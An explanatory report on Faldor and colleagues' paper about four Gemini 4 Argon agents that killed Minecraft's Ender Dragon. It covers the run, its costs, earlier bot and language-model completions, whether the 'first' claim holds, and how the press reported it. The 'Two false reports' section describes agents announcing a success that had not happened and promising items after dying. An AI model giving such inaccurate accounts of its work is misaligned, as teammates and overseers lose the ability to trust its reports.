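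The first player entered the End at 13h33, and the dragon died 13 hours and 41 minutes later. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* reported that the team spent about half the run fighting the dragon. This stage did take about half the run, but it also included building and many trips back from the Overworld.

The dragon killed the players 69 times, or about once every 12 minutes. After each death, the player had to travel from the Overworld through the stronghold to get back to the End. Players arrive there on a small platform away from the main island, so the agents built a bridge from it and a staircase up the island's cliff.

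Between attempts they studied the dragon through their programs. Mineflayer gave them its internal state, including the number of the behavior phase it was in, such as flying or perching. From this and from their deaths they wrote rules:

- Never wait on the arrival platform.
- Approach the dragon only while it is perched.
- If the dragon gets stuck, leave the End to reset it.

To follow the last rule, the agents had to die on purpose. They had no other way out of the End, so they jumped into the void around the islands, a shortcut human players also use. The server keeps the End running as long as any player is there, so all four had to leave. They jumped within six minutes of each other, about seventeen and a half hours into the run. The empty dimension then unloaded, so the dragon would start afresh when they came back.

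### The crystals and the dirt pillars

The team's rules didn't cover the ten crystals, which kept restoring the dragon to full health. The agents could attack safely only while the dragon perched. If it flew off and healed before landing again, their damage was undone, however well they fought.

About 21 hours into the run, after the team had been fighting for more than seven hours, auratian pointed this out to the others. Argon had very likely learned in training what the crystals do. The agents could also have noticed the problem from the dragon's health, which their programs could read. Neither the training nor the health readings led them to destroy a crystal in those first seven hours.

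Reaching the crystals was a separate problem, because obsidian is extremely hard to dig through. The solution auratian worked out needed no pickaxe:

1. Stand beside a pillar and stack dirt underfoot to rise to the top.
2. Punch the crystal.
3. Dig back down through the dirt by hand.

The method suited a team that kept losing its equipment. Dirt is easy to collect in the Overworld without tools, so a player that had just died and lost everything could soon climb again.

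The team destroyed all ten crystals in four hours and forty minutes, an average of 28 minutes each. Gyldenia destroyed six of them. This period began at 21h54, counting back from the last crystal. Either the agents took most of an hour to act on auratian's discovery, or auratian made it somewhat later than "about 21 hours" suggests.

With the crystals gone, the dragon could no longer heal. It died 39 minutes after the last crystal was destroyed, by Faldor and colleagues' count. The final blow came from bulicame, which had 2.5 of its 20 health points left, so one more hit could have made this attempt fail too.

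### Code that the agents kept and shared

Each program ran separately, but the agents could store values and functions on the server for later programs to use. By the time they won, they had 146 of these stored, including 42 helper functions that saved them from reprogramming routine jobs such as counting items or making a player walk for a set time.

Nineteen minutes into the run, gyldenia warned the team about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting command and explained how to avoid it. A helper function containing the fix appears in 655 programs, or 24% of the total, and all four agents used it.

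When a program reached its time limit, control returned to the agent, but some of the program's code could keep running. The agent's next program might then move the player north while the old one was still moving it south. To prevent this, the agents used a counter to make leftover code stop. In a typical design of this kind, each new program raises the counter by one, and older code checks the number and stops if it has changed. More than half of all programs, 1,519 of them, refer to the counter.

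The agents also wrote a background loop that kept a player afloat in water, which is useful in the gaps between programs.

### How much of the teamwork was spontaneous

Faldor and colleagues describe the team's habits as emergent behaviors, meaning that nobody specified them in advance. This fits the roles, supply chests and rescues, which the instructions did not mention. But the instructions did ask the agents to keep shared notes, build tools and report honestly, so the agents were partly following instructions when they shared the warning about crafting and the lessons from the Nether.

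The roles were also loose. The table combines each agent's output with its main contributions.

| Agent | Programs | Chat messages | Main contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| janesick | 646 | 50 | Made tools, found the fortress, located the stronghold |
| gyldenia | 727 | 79 | Gathered food and supplies, destroyed six crystals |
| auratian | 735 | 53 | Lit the Nether portal, explained the crystals and how to reach them |
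| bulicame | 675 | 47 | Helped build the Enderman shelters, recovered the eyes, killed the dragon |

No agent did much more of the programming than the others. The agent that had gathered food destroyed most of the crystals in the End.

The team sent 229 messages before the win, or one per player every 28 minutes and one for every 12 programs, so the agents did most of their work without discussing it. They posted the coordinates of chests, portals and dangers, and warned each other of urgent threats. They kept notes on the quirks of their tools in shared memory.

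### Two false reports

Some of the messages were wrong. In one case auratian's program announced a success that had not happened, because the agent had written the announcement into the program without a check that the action had worked. Two minutes later auratian withdrew the claim, explaining that "my previous chat was an unguarded script branch".

The other false report came from janesick, which told the team one second after burning to death that it was coming back with twelve blaze powder. gyldenia pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. The timing suggests the same kind of mistake, since one second is very little time for an agent to read about its death and write a new message, but a program can send a prepared one immediately.

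If the others had believed that the powder was on its way, they might have stopped collecting more. The agents caught both errors within minutes, one by checking its own work and the other by comparing a teammate's claim with the death message in the game.

### Deaths and errors

The team died 605 times before the win. On average, each player died about once every 11 minutes, or nearly twice in each 20-minute Minecraft day. Monsters caused most of the deaths. The dragon killed players 69 times, only 11% of the total.

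The number of deaths slightly overstates the number of failures because it includes the deliberate jumps into the void. Some deaths also did little harm, since a player carrying nothing lost only the time it took to walk back. But the death that dropped all twelve eyes could have set the team back by hours.

Roughly 600 programs, or 22%, ended in an error. This is not the same as the share of tasks that failed, because a program can do most of its job before an error stops it, or run without errors and achieve nothing, such as when it attacks the dragon while the dragon is healing. Errors also helped the agents when the message showed what to correct.

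The six server restarts paused the world for only about 20 minutes in total, and the run time of 27 hours and 14 minutes includes those pauses.

### How the researchers verified the win

The two false reports show why an agent's chat message would be weak evidence that the dragon was dead. Faldor and colleagues rely instead on the server log, which records at 27h14 that bulicame had made the advancement "Free the End". Minecraft awards this advancement, and produces the log line, when it registers that the dragon has been killed.

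The players' programs provide a second record. They read the dragon's health during the final fight, and the researchers charted the readings.

An advancement shows that the dragon died, but not whether the players cheated. A server command can grant an advancement or kill a creature outright, but cheats were off and none of the recorded programs used such a command.

### What the run cost

By the time they won, the four players had made roughly 24,000 calls to the model, using about 1.35 billion input tokens and 16 million output tokens. A token is a unit of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. About 4 million of the output tokens were thinking, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers.

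Input was more than 80 times larger than output because an agent rereads much of its history each time it calls the model. The average call took in about 56,000 tokens and produced fewer than 700. The system served 91% of the input from a cache of text the model had already processed, for which providers usually charge much less.

At Google's introductory prices for Gemini 4 Argon, the run cost about $520 up to the win, or $19 an hour for the whole team. At standard prices, it would have cost $1,040. The full session, which includes the Observer and another day of activity after the dragon's death, cost about $810, or $1,620 at standard prices.

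Faldor and colleagues calculated these amounts from token counts and list prices. The amounts are roughly what a customer would pay for the model's work, not what Google spent to run it, and they exclude the cloud machines and the researchers' time.

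## Earlier dragon kills by scripted bots and language models

Software had killed the Ender Dragon more than five years before the Gemini run. The oldest documented claim is for AltoClef, a scripted bot that followed a game strategy people had written in advance. Language models began reaching the dragon in late 2025, with varying amounts of human help.

### AltoClef's plan

AltoClef is a mod, an add-on that runs inside the player's copy of the game. Its author opened the code repository in December 2020. According to the project's own page, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *altoclef*, AltoClef became "the first bot to beat Minecraft fully autonomously" on May 24, 2021.

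AltoClef splits each task into smaller ones until it reaches something it can do directly. For example, if the task is to get an iron pickaxe and the player has no iron, getting iron becomes the next task. Defeating the dragon is a very large task of the same kind. In the Leiden University bachelor's thesis *BlockStep, an A\* algorithm toward Minecraft optimal world traversal for speedrunning*, Braam (2022) writes that AltoClef follows a detailed sequence of subgoals set in advance.

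The bot can also dodge projectiles and keep monsters away while it works on something else. Its code runs continuously, so it can respond to an attack at any moment, whereas the Gemini players had no program running about 60% of the time.

AltoClef's project page lists more than 400 items that the bot can obtain from a new survival world. Ghost in the Minecraft, the language-model agent from 2023, obtained 262. The 262 figure is better supported, because Zhu and colleagues tested their agent on each item, while AltoClef's figure comes from its author's description. The author also updated the page after the 2021 win, so the bot may have had fewer skills when it won.

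### How Baritone moves the player

AltoClef uses Baritone for walking. Baritone is a separate open-source program that 54 people had worked on over four years by the time of Braam's thesis. It finds routes with A\*, as does the pathfinder that the Gemini agents received. Baritone does not include a strategy for the game, so another program must choose the destination.

Baritone walks in only eight directions, 45 degrees apart. Braam attributes this limit to how Minecraft handles input. The game reads the player's controls every 50 milliseconds, so a jump can start up to 50 milliseconds late. A sprinting player covers about 0.28 blocks in that time, enough to miss a narrow landing. Baritone therefore needs a safe area to jump from instead of a single point. That area differs for every angle and is often slow to calculate, so the developers kept the eight safest angles.

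The limit makes some routes longer. If the destination is *a* blocks away along one axis and *b* along the other, with *a* at least as large as *b*, the distances over open ground are

- in a straight line: √(*a*² + *b*²)
- in eight directions: *a* + (√2 − 1)*b*

A place 100 blocks east and 41 blocks north is 108 blocks away in a straight line, but 117 blocks away for a bot that moves in only eight directions. That route is about 8% longer, which is close to the worst case. Braam wrote a pathfinder that allows more angles, and it found a faster path than Baritone in 85% of the cases tested. A few percent can decide a speedrun, an attempt to finish the game as fast as possible, but makes little difference to whether a bot finishes at all.

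### How fast AltoClef was, and how reliable

According to Braam's thesis, AltoClef finished the game in under three hours, less than a ninth of the time the four Gemini agents took. The thesis gives this time in one sentence, without specifying whether it was for the May 2021 win.

Braam calls three hours comparable to what most human beginners need, but that seems too fast. Faldor and colleagues cite a median of 45 hours to finish the game's main story, from HowLongToBeat, a website that collects completion times. Many of those players presumably spent time building and exploring, so a beginner who headed straight for the dragon would need less.

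The thesis also describes Minecraft as a game "yet to be won by a computer", although it reports AltoClef's completion a few lines later. Braam was comparing programs with the best human players, whose record at the time was just under ten minutes. AltoClef could not come close to that time because its plan included steps that a speedrunner would skip.

Braam's remarks on other people's software need some caution. Braam writes in the thesis that MineDojo's agent could complete every step on the way to the dragon, but in Fan and colleagues' own tests it never beat an Enderman. Braam also criticizes AltoClef because the bot could see through obstacles, using game data that players don't normally get. The Gemini agents had the same advantage through Mineflayer.

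The project page links to a video of the first win but does not give the difficulty, the seed or the number of failed attempts, so readers can't tell from the page how reliably the bot wins.

### A leaderboard for automated runs

AltoClef was not the only bot of its kind. The organizers of a community leaderboard for automated Minecraft runs wanted to see how far automation could go, and did not want rehearsed runs on set seeds. Their main rules are:

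- A person may give the game at most one input in the whole run, such as a chat command or a key press. Any help beyond that, even by accident, means starting again.
- The bot's author must publish its source code.
- A video must show the entire run, including the loading of the world.
- The bot must be able to join an unmodified server and complete the run there.
- The bot may not duplicate items, reach farther than four blocks or fake actions that the player lacks the means to perform.

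These bans do not mention reading the positions of hidden blocks. The rules allow a bot to control the game through a mod, as AltoClef does, or to read the screen and simulate key presses.

A bot is also allowed to reset the game by itself, and the clock starts only when the player first moves. It can therefore abandon worlds until an attempt goes well, and the video needs to show only that attempt. A leaderboard entry is good evidence that a bot can finish the game, but not of how often it does.

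The list has ten videos from MarvionKirito and one each from James Green, TacoTechnica, badpiggies007 and SquidScopes. AltoClef's page cites TacoTechnica's video as proof of the first win, so TacoTechnica is presumably the bot's author. The list does not give dates, times or bot names. Programmers had made 171 copies of AltoClef's public code by September 2024, so some of the other videos may show versions of the same bot.

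A Reddit user called Yanniway made another bot. The gaming site Sportskeeda described it from a 47-second video that shows only the fight in the End. The bot waits at the central pillar until the dragon comes close, then sets off beds next to it. Beds explode in the End when a player tries to sleep in them, and human speedrunners use them as bombs. The bot loses one heart of health.

Yanniway says that the bot can play the whole game, and that it climbs the towers and destroys the crystals if it runs short of beds. Its maker had therefore programmed this step in advance, while the Gemini agents arrived at it after more than seven hours of fighting. Yanniway's statement is the only evidence that the bot can play the whole game. Sportskeeda also writes that the bot receives "live commands" during the fight, but does not make clear whether a person or the program issued them.

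### Neuro-sama's win with human helpers

In the first language-model case, people were in the game throughout. Neuro-sama, created by Vedal987, is an animated character that streams on the video site Twitch and speaks words generated by a language model. GameSpot's *AI VTuber Neuro-Sama Finally Completes Hardcore Minecraft, But Some Aren't Happy* reported that Neuro-sama defeated the Ender Dragon during a seven-hour stream. On December 24, 2025, *AI VTuber Neuro-Sama Just Obliterated Her Own Massive Twitch World Record* described the win as recent.

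Neuro-sama won in hardcore mode, which allows only one life and was the strictest setting of any win described here. But Vedal987 and two other players, Filian and Crelly, helped directly. GameSpot reported that Crelly spent most of the late game distracting Neuro-sama to keep it out of danger. Neuro-sama also wore a carved pumpkin, which stops Endermen from attacking a player who looks at them but blocks most of the view.

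Neuro-sama won on run 87, after earlier attempts that included digging straight down and drowning in a lake. If all 86 earlier runs failed under similar conditions, the success rate was about 1% even with helpers. The result therefore shows little about what the model could do alone.

### A Claude agent with 37 tools

Faldor and colleagues cite two community projects from September 2026 that reported what they call "end-to-end dragon kills". They describe each project in only part of a sentence, with a reference, and focus on how it differed from their own setup.

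The earlier of the two comes from a developer or group called AI Bengineering, which published its code and a dataset under the name Mine AI MCP. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools. On September 15, 2026, a single agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 defeated the dragon on Normal difficulty using 37 high-level Minecraft tools.

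A high-level tool, like one of Voyager's helper functions, does a job that would otherwise take many separate actions. Voyager had only eight of these functions, but GPT-4 wrote programs that used them, so the two numbers are a poor measure of which agent had more help.

How much of the game each tool covers matters more. If one of the 37 tools handles the whole dragon fight, people wrote much of the strategy. If the tools only do jobs such as attacking the nearest creature, the model had to work out for itself that it should destroy the crystals first. Faldor and colleagues do not list the tools or say what instructions the agent had.

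In other respects the Claude agent had a harder game than the Gemini team. It played on Normal, where the dragon hits harder than on the Gemini team's Easy setting. It also played alone, so no teammate could recover its items after a death, as bulicame did for auratian. The paper does not give the seed, playing time or number of deaths for the Claude run, so the two runs are hard to compare on reliability and speed.

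### A Peaceful game on a known seed

The second project is by a developer named Malde, who created its repository on September 20, 2026, under the title "Astra and JEV Minecraft agent". It uses a planner to decide what to do next and a second model to pick the action, similar to the division in DEPS. The title suggests that the planner was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, although Faldor and colleagues do not name either model.

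Malde's agent played on Peaceful difficulty with a fixed speedrun seed, a world that people choose because its layout allows a fast finish. These two settings let the agent skip most of the usual route. If the game stayed on Peaceful throughout, the agent could not make Eyes of Ender, so the seed must have been one of the rare ones whose End portal is already open.

In such a world the agent can skip the Nether. The Gemini team took nine hours to get from lighting its Nether portal to making its first eyes of ender. The dragon's close attack is also harmless on Peaceful, though falls, lava and the void can still kill the agent.

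With a fixed seed, a person could also have given the agent a route in advance. Faldor and colleagues emphasize that their own agents received no route, but do not say whether Malde's agent received one.

### Tests that covered part of the game

Other language-model projects included the dragon fight without completing the game. *Parallelized Planning-Acting for Efficient LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Minecraft* (2025) gave a team of agents separate tasks for fighting the dragon and two other bosses. Before timing began, a single call to a language model divided the equipment among the agents, and the system then teleported them to the fight.

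The test left out everything before the End. During the fight, the agents received the dragon's health and the number of crystals left through the chat, which drew their attention to the crystals.

The agent in *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents*, which ran on GPT-6 Astra, attempted the long route instead and reached 16 of the 24 milestones. The best rival memory system averaged 12.7. The agent stores records of its past as files. To find a cave it visited earlier, it searches short text descriptions of what happened and where, then opens the original picture to check details the text leaves out. It mined a diamond from scratch in every attempt, so it got stuck later in the game.

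### The reported completions compared

The table includes the Gemini run for comparison. "Not stated" means that the accounts described above do not give the detail.

| | Date | Who wrote the strategy | Interface | Difficulty | Seed | Players | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AltoClef | May 24, 2021 | People | Mod inside the game, with Baritone | Not stated | Not stated | 1 | Video and public source code |
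| Yanniway's bot | Not stated | People | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 1 | Short video of the dragon fight; its maker's word for the rest |
| Neuro-sama | December 2025 | The model and three human players | Not stated | Hardcore | Not stated | 4 | Live stream and press reports |
| AI Bengineering | September 15, 2026 | The model, with tools from people; their share not stated | 37 high-level tools | Normal | Not stated | 1 | Public code and dataset |
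| Malde | September or October 2026 | A planner model; any human-written route not stated | Action-selection model | Peaceful | Fixed speedrun seed | Not stated | Public code |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Reported October 2026 | The model | Its own programs, through Mineflayer | Easy | Random | 4 | Server log and recorded programs, as described in the paper |

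## Whether this was the first end-to-end autonomous completion

Faldor and colleagues claim in the paper's abstract that the run is, to their knowledge, the "first end-to-end autonomous completion of Minecraft by AI agents". In the same sentence, they add that the agents used "only the standard Mineflayer library" and had no pre-scouted seed and no "other game-specific tools written by humans".

Read broadly, the words after the comma mean that no AI agent had ever completed Minecraft, and the rest of the sentence explains how the Gemini team did it. Read narrowly, they mean that no agent had completed it under these conditions, though others may have done so under different ones.

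The punctuation suggests the broad claim. If someone announced "the first crossing of the desert by car, achieved without a guide", most people would conclude that nobody had crossed it by car before. But later in the paper, Faldor and colleagues cite two other projects that reported "end-to-end dragon kills". They do not dispute either report, and they write that their own setting "differs mainly in what the agents were given". This makes sense only if they mean the narrow claim, which a person who reads only the abstract would not know.

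Any earlier completion by an AI agent would refute the broad claim, no matter how much help the agent had, but only one that met every condition in the table would refute the narrow claim.

| Condition | AltoClef | Neuro-sama | Claude Opus 5 | Malde's agent | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killed the dragon, starting from a new world | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human help during play | Yes | No | None reported | None reported | Yes |
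| AI agent | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only the standard Mineflayer library | No | Not stated | No | Not stated | Yes, plus a pathfinder |
| No pre-scouted seed | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No | Yes |
| No other human-written game tools | No | Not stated | No | Not stated | Yes |

The entries for the four earlier cases rest largely on what their makers, journalists or Faldor and colleagues reported.

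### What counts as a completion

Players generally count killing the dragon as completing the game, and Braam measures a run from the start of a new world to the dragon's death. According to the encyclopedia article *Minecraft speedrunning*, speedrunners must also enter the portal back to the Overworld that opens in the middle of the End.

The Gemini agents' objective ended with the dragon's defeat, "the only criterion" in their instructions. Faldor and colleagues do not report whether any player went through the portal afterwards. Walking into it is a very small part of the game, and the players had another day in the same world to do it, so the difference between killing the dragon and entering the portal matters little.

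"End-to-end" excludes tests that start partway through, such as the 2025 experiment in which the system teleported its agents to the dragon. It does not require an agent to go through every stage. Faldor and colleagues describe the win by Malde's agent as end-to-end even though the agent probably skipped the Nether, since a player on Peaceful can't make Eyes of Ender.

Faldor and colleagues also don't limit their claim to a particular difficulty, though they state the Easy setting in the sentence before it and again among the limitations. This helps their claim against the Claude agent, which won on Normal. It also means that the fixed seed, not the Peaceful setting, separates Malde's agent from theirs.

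### AltoClef and the meaning of "AI agent"

Five years earlier, AltoClef's author had claimed nearly the same first on the project page that Ecosyste.ms reproduces. The important difference is that the earlier claim was about a "bot", while Faldor and colleagues' claim is about AI agents.

There is a good case that AltoClef was autonomous. Braam calls it "an autonomous computer program", and the video of its win appears on the leaderboard for automated runs, where a person is allowed a single input. The Gemini agents also needed human input, since people had to start them and give them a goal.

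The broad claim is therefore true only if a scripted bot like AltoClef does not count as an AI agent. One argument for excluding scripted bots is that they do not work out what to do. People gave AltoClef its sequence of subgoals, so its win shows that those people understood the game well enough to code a plan for it, whereas the Gemini agents had to decide for themselves what to do next.

A definition from Jim Fan, an NVIDIA scientist who worked on Voyager, supports this view. In NVIDIA's *A Mine-Blowing Breakthrough*, a summary of a podcast interview, Fan describes AI agents as models that act, see the consequences and then improve themselves. AltoClef acts and reacts, but its author made the improvements. The Gemini agents saved working functions and lessons for later use, which is a limited form of self-improvement.

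Braam's wording supports the same conclusion. The thesis refers to AltoClef as a program and a bot, and to the learning systems from MineRL and MineDojo as AI agents. Braam wrote it in 2022 and had no stake in the Gemini claim.

There are also good reasons to count AltoClef as an AI agent. The NVIDIA summary also describes many current AI agents as programmed for specific objectives, such as beating a game as quickly as possible, and AltoClef fits that description. It plans routes with A\*, a standard topic in AI textbooks. Researchers have also accepted hand-written programs before. In the 2021 MineRL competition, the runner-up in the unrestricted track had written most of its agent's behavior by hand.

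In 2026, people usually use "AI agent" more narrowly, to mean a system built on a language model. Faldor and colleagues could reasonably have adopted this meaning, but they never define the term. They also don't cite AltoClef or any other scripted bot that finished the game, so readers can't tell whether they considered AltoClef and excluded it or had not heard of it. By September 2024, 685 people had starred its code on GitHub, a code-sharing site where a star is roughly a bookmark, so the project was not obscure. A sentence in the review of earlier work would have been enough to address it.

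The narrow claim doesn't depend on whether AltoClef counts as an AI agent. AltoClef relied on Baritone and on a strategy that people had written for Minecraft, so it doesn't meet the claim's conditions on tools.

### The language-model wins

Neuro-sama's win was the earliest reported for a language model, but three people helped during play, so it does not contradict either version of the claim.

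The Claude Opus 5 agent is a much more serious challenge to the broad claim. It is an AI agent by any definition, and Faldor and colleagues report no human help during its run. They distinguish it from their own agents because it had 37 high-level Minecraft tools. Those tools made the game easier, but they don't make the win less autonomous if autonomy means that nobody helped during play, which is the sense that matters for AltoClef and the Gemini team. If the Claude agent won before the Gemini agents did, the broad claim is false.

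The 37 tools do keep the Claude agent outside the narrow claim, because the Gemini agents received nothing like them. But "written by humans" is a weak criterion in 2026, because the developer may have had an AI model write some or all of the tools, and they would have helped the agent just as much. It matters more that the agent had the tools before it started and did not have to make them itself.

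Malde's agent likewise challenges the broad claim but not the narrow one, because it played on a fixed speedrun seed.

### Whether Mineflayer is itself a human-written game tool

Mineflayer is software made only for Minecraft, so an agent that uses it has human-written, game-specific help. Faldor and colleagues concede this by excluding only "other" tools of that kind.

The agents had a pathfinder, which PrismarineJS distributes separately from the main library, so they had more than "only the standard Mineflayer library". Faldor and colleagues write in the body of the paper that the agents received the library "with its pathfinding plugin", and they list the plugin among the limitations. Leaving it out of the abstract is a small omission, but the pathfinder is a substantial piece of software.

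The word "standard" also matters, because it means that Faldor and colleagues did not tailor the library to their own agents. But AltoClef is published code too, and an agent that downloaded and ran it would have a complete strategy for killing the dragon. The relevant difference is how much of the game the code already handles. Mineflayer and its pathfinder can get a player to a given block and dig it up, but they cannot determine that the player needs blaze rods.

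The Claude agent's 37 tools may fall anywhere between Mineflayer and AltoClef in this respect. AI Bengineering published the code, so anyone can check.

### Seeing through rock

Mineflayer also let the agents look up blocks behind solid rock and read the dragon's internal state. Braam, who objected to this kind of access in AltoClef, devotes a section of the thesis to stopping programs that can read world data from cheating.

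The search for the stronghold shows how useful this access can be. The portal room was 43 blocks horizontally from the crossing that janesick calculated. A Minecraft server with ordinary settings sends a player the terrain for well over 100 blocks in every direction, down to the bottom of the world, so a program at the crossing could have found the portal's frame with a single search. A human player would have to dig down and explore the corridors. Faldor and colleagues do not report whether the agents took this shortcut.

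The number of the dragon's behavior phase was probably less valuable, since a person can see whether the dragon is flying or perched.

Faldor and colleagues reply by listing this access first among the limitations, which is a fair answer with respect to the claim. "Autonomous" means that no person was helping, even if the agents saw more than a person would. Someone who rejects the Gemini win because of the extra information would have to reject AltoClef's for the same reason, leaving no scripted rival from 2021.

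The agents' instructions permitted "any means" within the rules of survival mode. Administrators of many multiplayer servers ban software that reveals hidden ore. The Gemini team was alone on its server, so it gained no advantage over other players, but a first autonomous completion under those servers' rules would be a different and harder achievement.

### Whether the agents knew the world in advance

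There is good but incomplete evidence that nobody scouted the world. The server generated it from a random seed, and the researchers write that this was their first launch, so they did not try several worlds and report the best one.

The agents' behavior is also consistent with their not knowing the map. They took more than ten hours to locate the stronghold. With the seed and a map website, they could have looked up its position within minutes of starting.

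Faldor and colleagues write that the instructions explained "where the server records the game", but they do not specify whether the agents could read the saved world there as well as the log of chat, deaths and advancements. This leaves a small gap, because a saved Minecraft world contains its seed, which can be used to locate the stronghold. The researchers do report that the players could interact with the game only through one program, that neither the chat nor the Observer's report mentions a web source, and that nobody found any cheating. The two throws that janesick used to find the stronghold are stronger evidence than any of these, because an agent that already knew the location would have had no reason to use valuable eyes of ender to find it.

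### Knowledge from training

Gemini 4 Argon's knowledge of the route to the dragon came from people, who wrote the guides, wiki pages and example programs in its training data, just as AltoClef's plan came from its author. A critic could ask why this does not disqualify Gemini if a human-written plan disqualifies AltoClef.

Faldor and colleagues answer that they were testing how well agents could use such knowledge. This limits what the win means, but it does not fully address the critic's point about consistency.

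Knowing about a plan is different from having it as executable code. AltoClef's code fixes the order of the steps, whereas Argon had to recall the right fact at the right moment and then write a program that used it. The agents' seven-hour delay over the crystals shows how badly they could fail at this.

Human players also learn from guides, and a player who has read the wiki still gets credit for the win. Disqualifying agents for learning from guides would rule out every language-model agent, including the Claude agent, so that standard can't be used to determine which of them was first.

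### Restarts from saved games

The Gemini team's server restarted from a save six times. Whether the run counts as a completion depends on whether those restarts undid the agents' own failures, because a player who reloads a saved game after every mistake has not completed it in the ordinary sense.

Faldor and colleagues treat the restarts as a handicap, writing that each one interrupted the game. They do not discuss whether any restart undid a death. The team died 605 times in just over 27 hours, or about once every 2.7 minutes. The server saved every five minutes, so a restart at a random moment would erase two and a half minutes of play on average and five at most. As a rough estimate, six restarts would erase about 15 minutes on average, in which the team would typically have died five or six times, and at most 30 minutes, or about 11 deaths at the same rate.

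Those figures are very small compared with 605, and the same restarts would have erased any progress made in those minutes. One lucky restart could still have mattered, for example by restoring a full set of Eyes of Ender. In the known rescue of the eyes, bulicame picked them up in the normal way, without a restart. A table listing the deaths and losses just before each of the six restarts would remove the remaining doubt.

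The server went back to a save after a failure, not when a player asked for it. The Observer was allowed to step in when the environment itself broke, such as when a tool failed, but not to affect the players' strategy. Server repairs are therefore a weak objection to calling the run "end-to-end" and no real objection to calling it "autonomous". That would change if an agent had learned to cause a crash on purpose, but the Observer reported no such exploit.

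### Which run came first

The Claude agent won on September 15, 2026. Faldor and colleagues give no date for the Gemini agents' win, so it is unclear which came first.

Other dates narrow the range only slightly. Hawking (2026), in *Four AI Agents Have Slain Minecraft's Ender Dragon*, reported on October 19 that the researchers had submitted the paper the previous week. The session lasted a little over two days, including the day of activity after the win, so it must have started at least that long before they finished the paper. These dates put the start no later than mid-October but don't establish an earliest date. A company can use its own model before releasing it, so the agents could have played before September 15 or several weeks after.

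If the Gemini run came first, Faldor and colleagues could defend the broad claim for language-model agents, though they would still have to explain why AltoClef does not count. If it came later, they could defend only the narrow claim. The Claude project was published first, since Faldor and colleagues cited it. They could settle which win came first by publishing the date from the server log.

### How the press reported the claim

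Journalists covered the run widely on October 19 and 20, and several left out the claim's conditions. In Hawking's article for Gizmodo, for example, the line under the headline quotes the claim only as far as the comma, with a full stop after "AI agents", and so presents the broad claim as the researchers' own words. Further down, however, Hawking quotes the whole sentence, explains what Mineflayer is, and makes clear that the agents did not control their characters directly and that the run was mainly a test of coding.

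The strongest version of the claim came from the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, whose headline was *ШІ-агенти Google першими у світі отримали унікальне досягнення в Minecraft* (2026), or "Google's AI agents were the first in the world to earn a unique achievement in Minecraft." The summary attributes the claim to the researchers, but neither the headline nor the summary includes its conditions. The "Free the End" advancement was not unique, because the game awards it to any player who kills the dragon.

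Miranda (2026) carried the Spanish headline *Gemini 4 logra lo imposible y termina 'Minecraft' sin ayuda humana* ("Gemini 4 achieves the impossible and finishes 'Minecraft' without human help"). A bot had already done this in 2021, and Faldor and colleagues themselves cite two language-model projects that reported doing so.

Other headline writers avoided the word "first". Dent (2026) used the headline *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention*, which the paper supports. Tom's Hardware attributed the result to Google DeepMind and put the Easy difficulty, the 605 deaths and the cost in its headline, giving readers several of the facts they needed to judge the result.

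Leong (2026), in *Google's Gemini AI Agents Beat Minecraft After 27 Hours And No Human Help*, kept the condition about pre-scouted seeds but wrongly credited the agents with "multimodal reasoning", which means working with images or sound as well as text. The agents received only text, so the error makes the run sound closer to the way people play than it was.

None of these outlets could have reported an official record, because no official body was involved. Faldor and colleagues describe the work as independent research that is not approved by or affiliated with Mojang or its owner, Microsoft.

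### The strongest claim the evidence supports

The paper does not support the broad claim, because it gives neither a reason to exclude AltoClef nor a date before September 15, 2026. The narrow claim doesn't depend on either, but it has to mention the pathfinder, which the abstract leaves out.

Faldor and colleagues limited their claim to AI agents, but the narrow claim could cover all software because no scripted bot meets the other conditions. On the available evidence, the Gemini run is the first known case of any software defeating the Ender Dragon from a new world with a random seed, without human input during play, instructions on how to play, or ready-made game code beyond the published Mineflayer library and its pathfinder.

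## What one win shows about the agents' abilities

The Gemini run proves that four agents with this setup can finish Minecraft. It is much weaker evidence of how often they would succeed, how they compare with people, or which parts of the setup they needed. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that a single run cannot show how reliable the setup is.

### How often the agents would win

A confidence interval gives the range of success rates that fit reasonably well with a result. For *n* wins in *n* attempts, the lower end *L* of the standard 95% interval is the rate at which a perfect record would happen by luck 2.5% of the time:

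*L*^*n* = 0.025, so *L* = 0.025^(1/*n*)

With one win in one attempt, the interval for the win rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. A team that wins one run in 30 and a team that wins every time could both have produced this result. The table shows how quickly more wins would narrow the range, and what the runs would cost at the introductory price of about $520 each.

| Wins without a loss | 95% interval for the success rate | Approximate cost |
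|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% to 100% | $520 |
| 5 | 48% to 100% | $2,600 |
| 10 | 69% to 100% | $5,200 |
| 20 | 83% to 100% | $10,400 |

The win is stronger evidence because it came on the first launch. If the true success rate were 5%, researchers who launched 20 runs would have a 64% chance of at least one win, while Faldor and colleagues would have had a 5% chance of winning on their first launch. A weaker selection effect remains, because a laboratory is less likely to write a paper about a first run that fails.

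A success rate also depends on a deadline, and Faldor and colleagues do not mention one. With a 20-hour limit, this run would have failed, because the team had not destroyed any crystals by then. Minecraft preserves most progress after a death, so a team that keeps trying may win eventually unless it gets permanently stuck. The time to finish may therefore be more informative than the success rate, but one run gives only one time. This run could have been many hours shorter if an agent had thought of the crystals sooner, or longer if nobody had recovered the twelve Eyes of Ender.

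The run gives better evidence about smaller skills, because the agents used them repeatedly. For example, they destroyed ten crystals, and 78% of their programs finished without an error. These repeated successes make it unlikely that the win came from one lucky program, although they were not independent trials, since the agents reused notes and code.

### Comparison with human players

Besides the 45-hour median for the main story, Faldor and colleagues give the human speed record on a random seed, which is under seven minutes. By the clock, the agents took about 60% of the median time. But there were four of them, so they used

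4 × 27.23 hours ≈ 109 player-hours

which is 2.4 times the median. The clock time matters to someone waiting for a result, while player-hours are a better measure of the effort behind it.

A program was running for only about 44 of those 109 hours (40%). That is close to the human median, but people's times include their pauses to think, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

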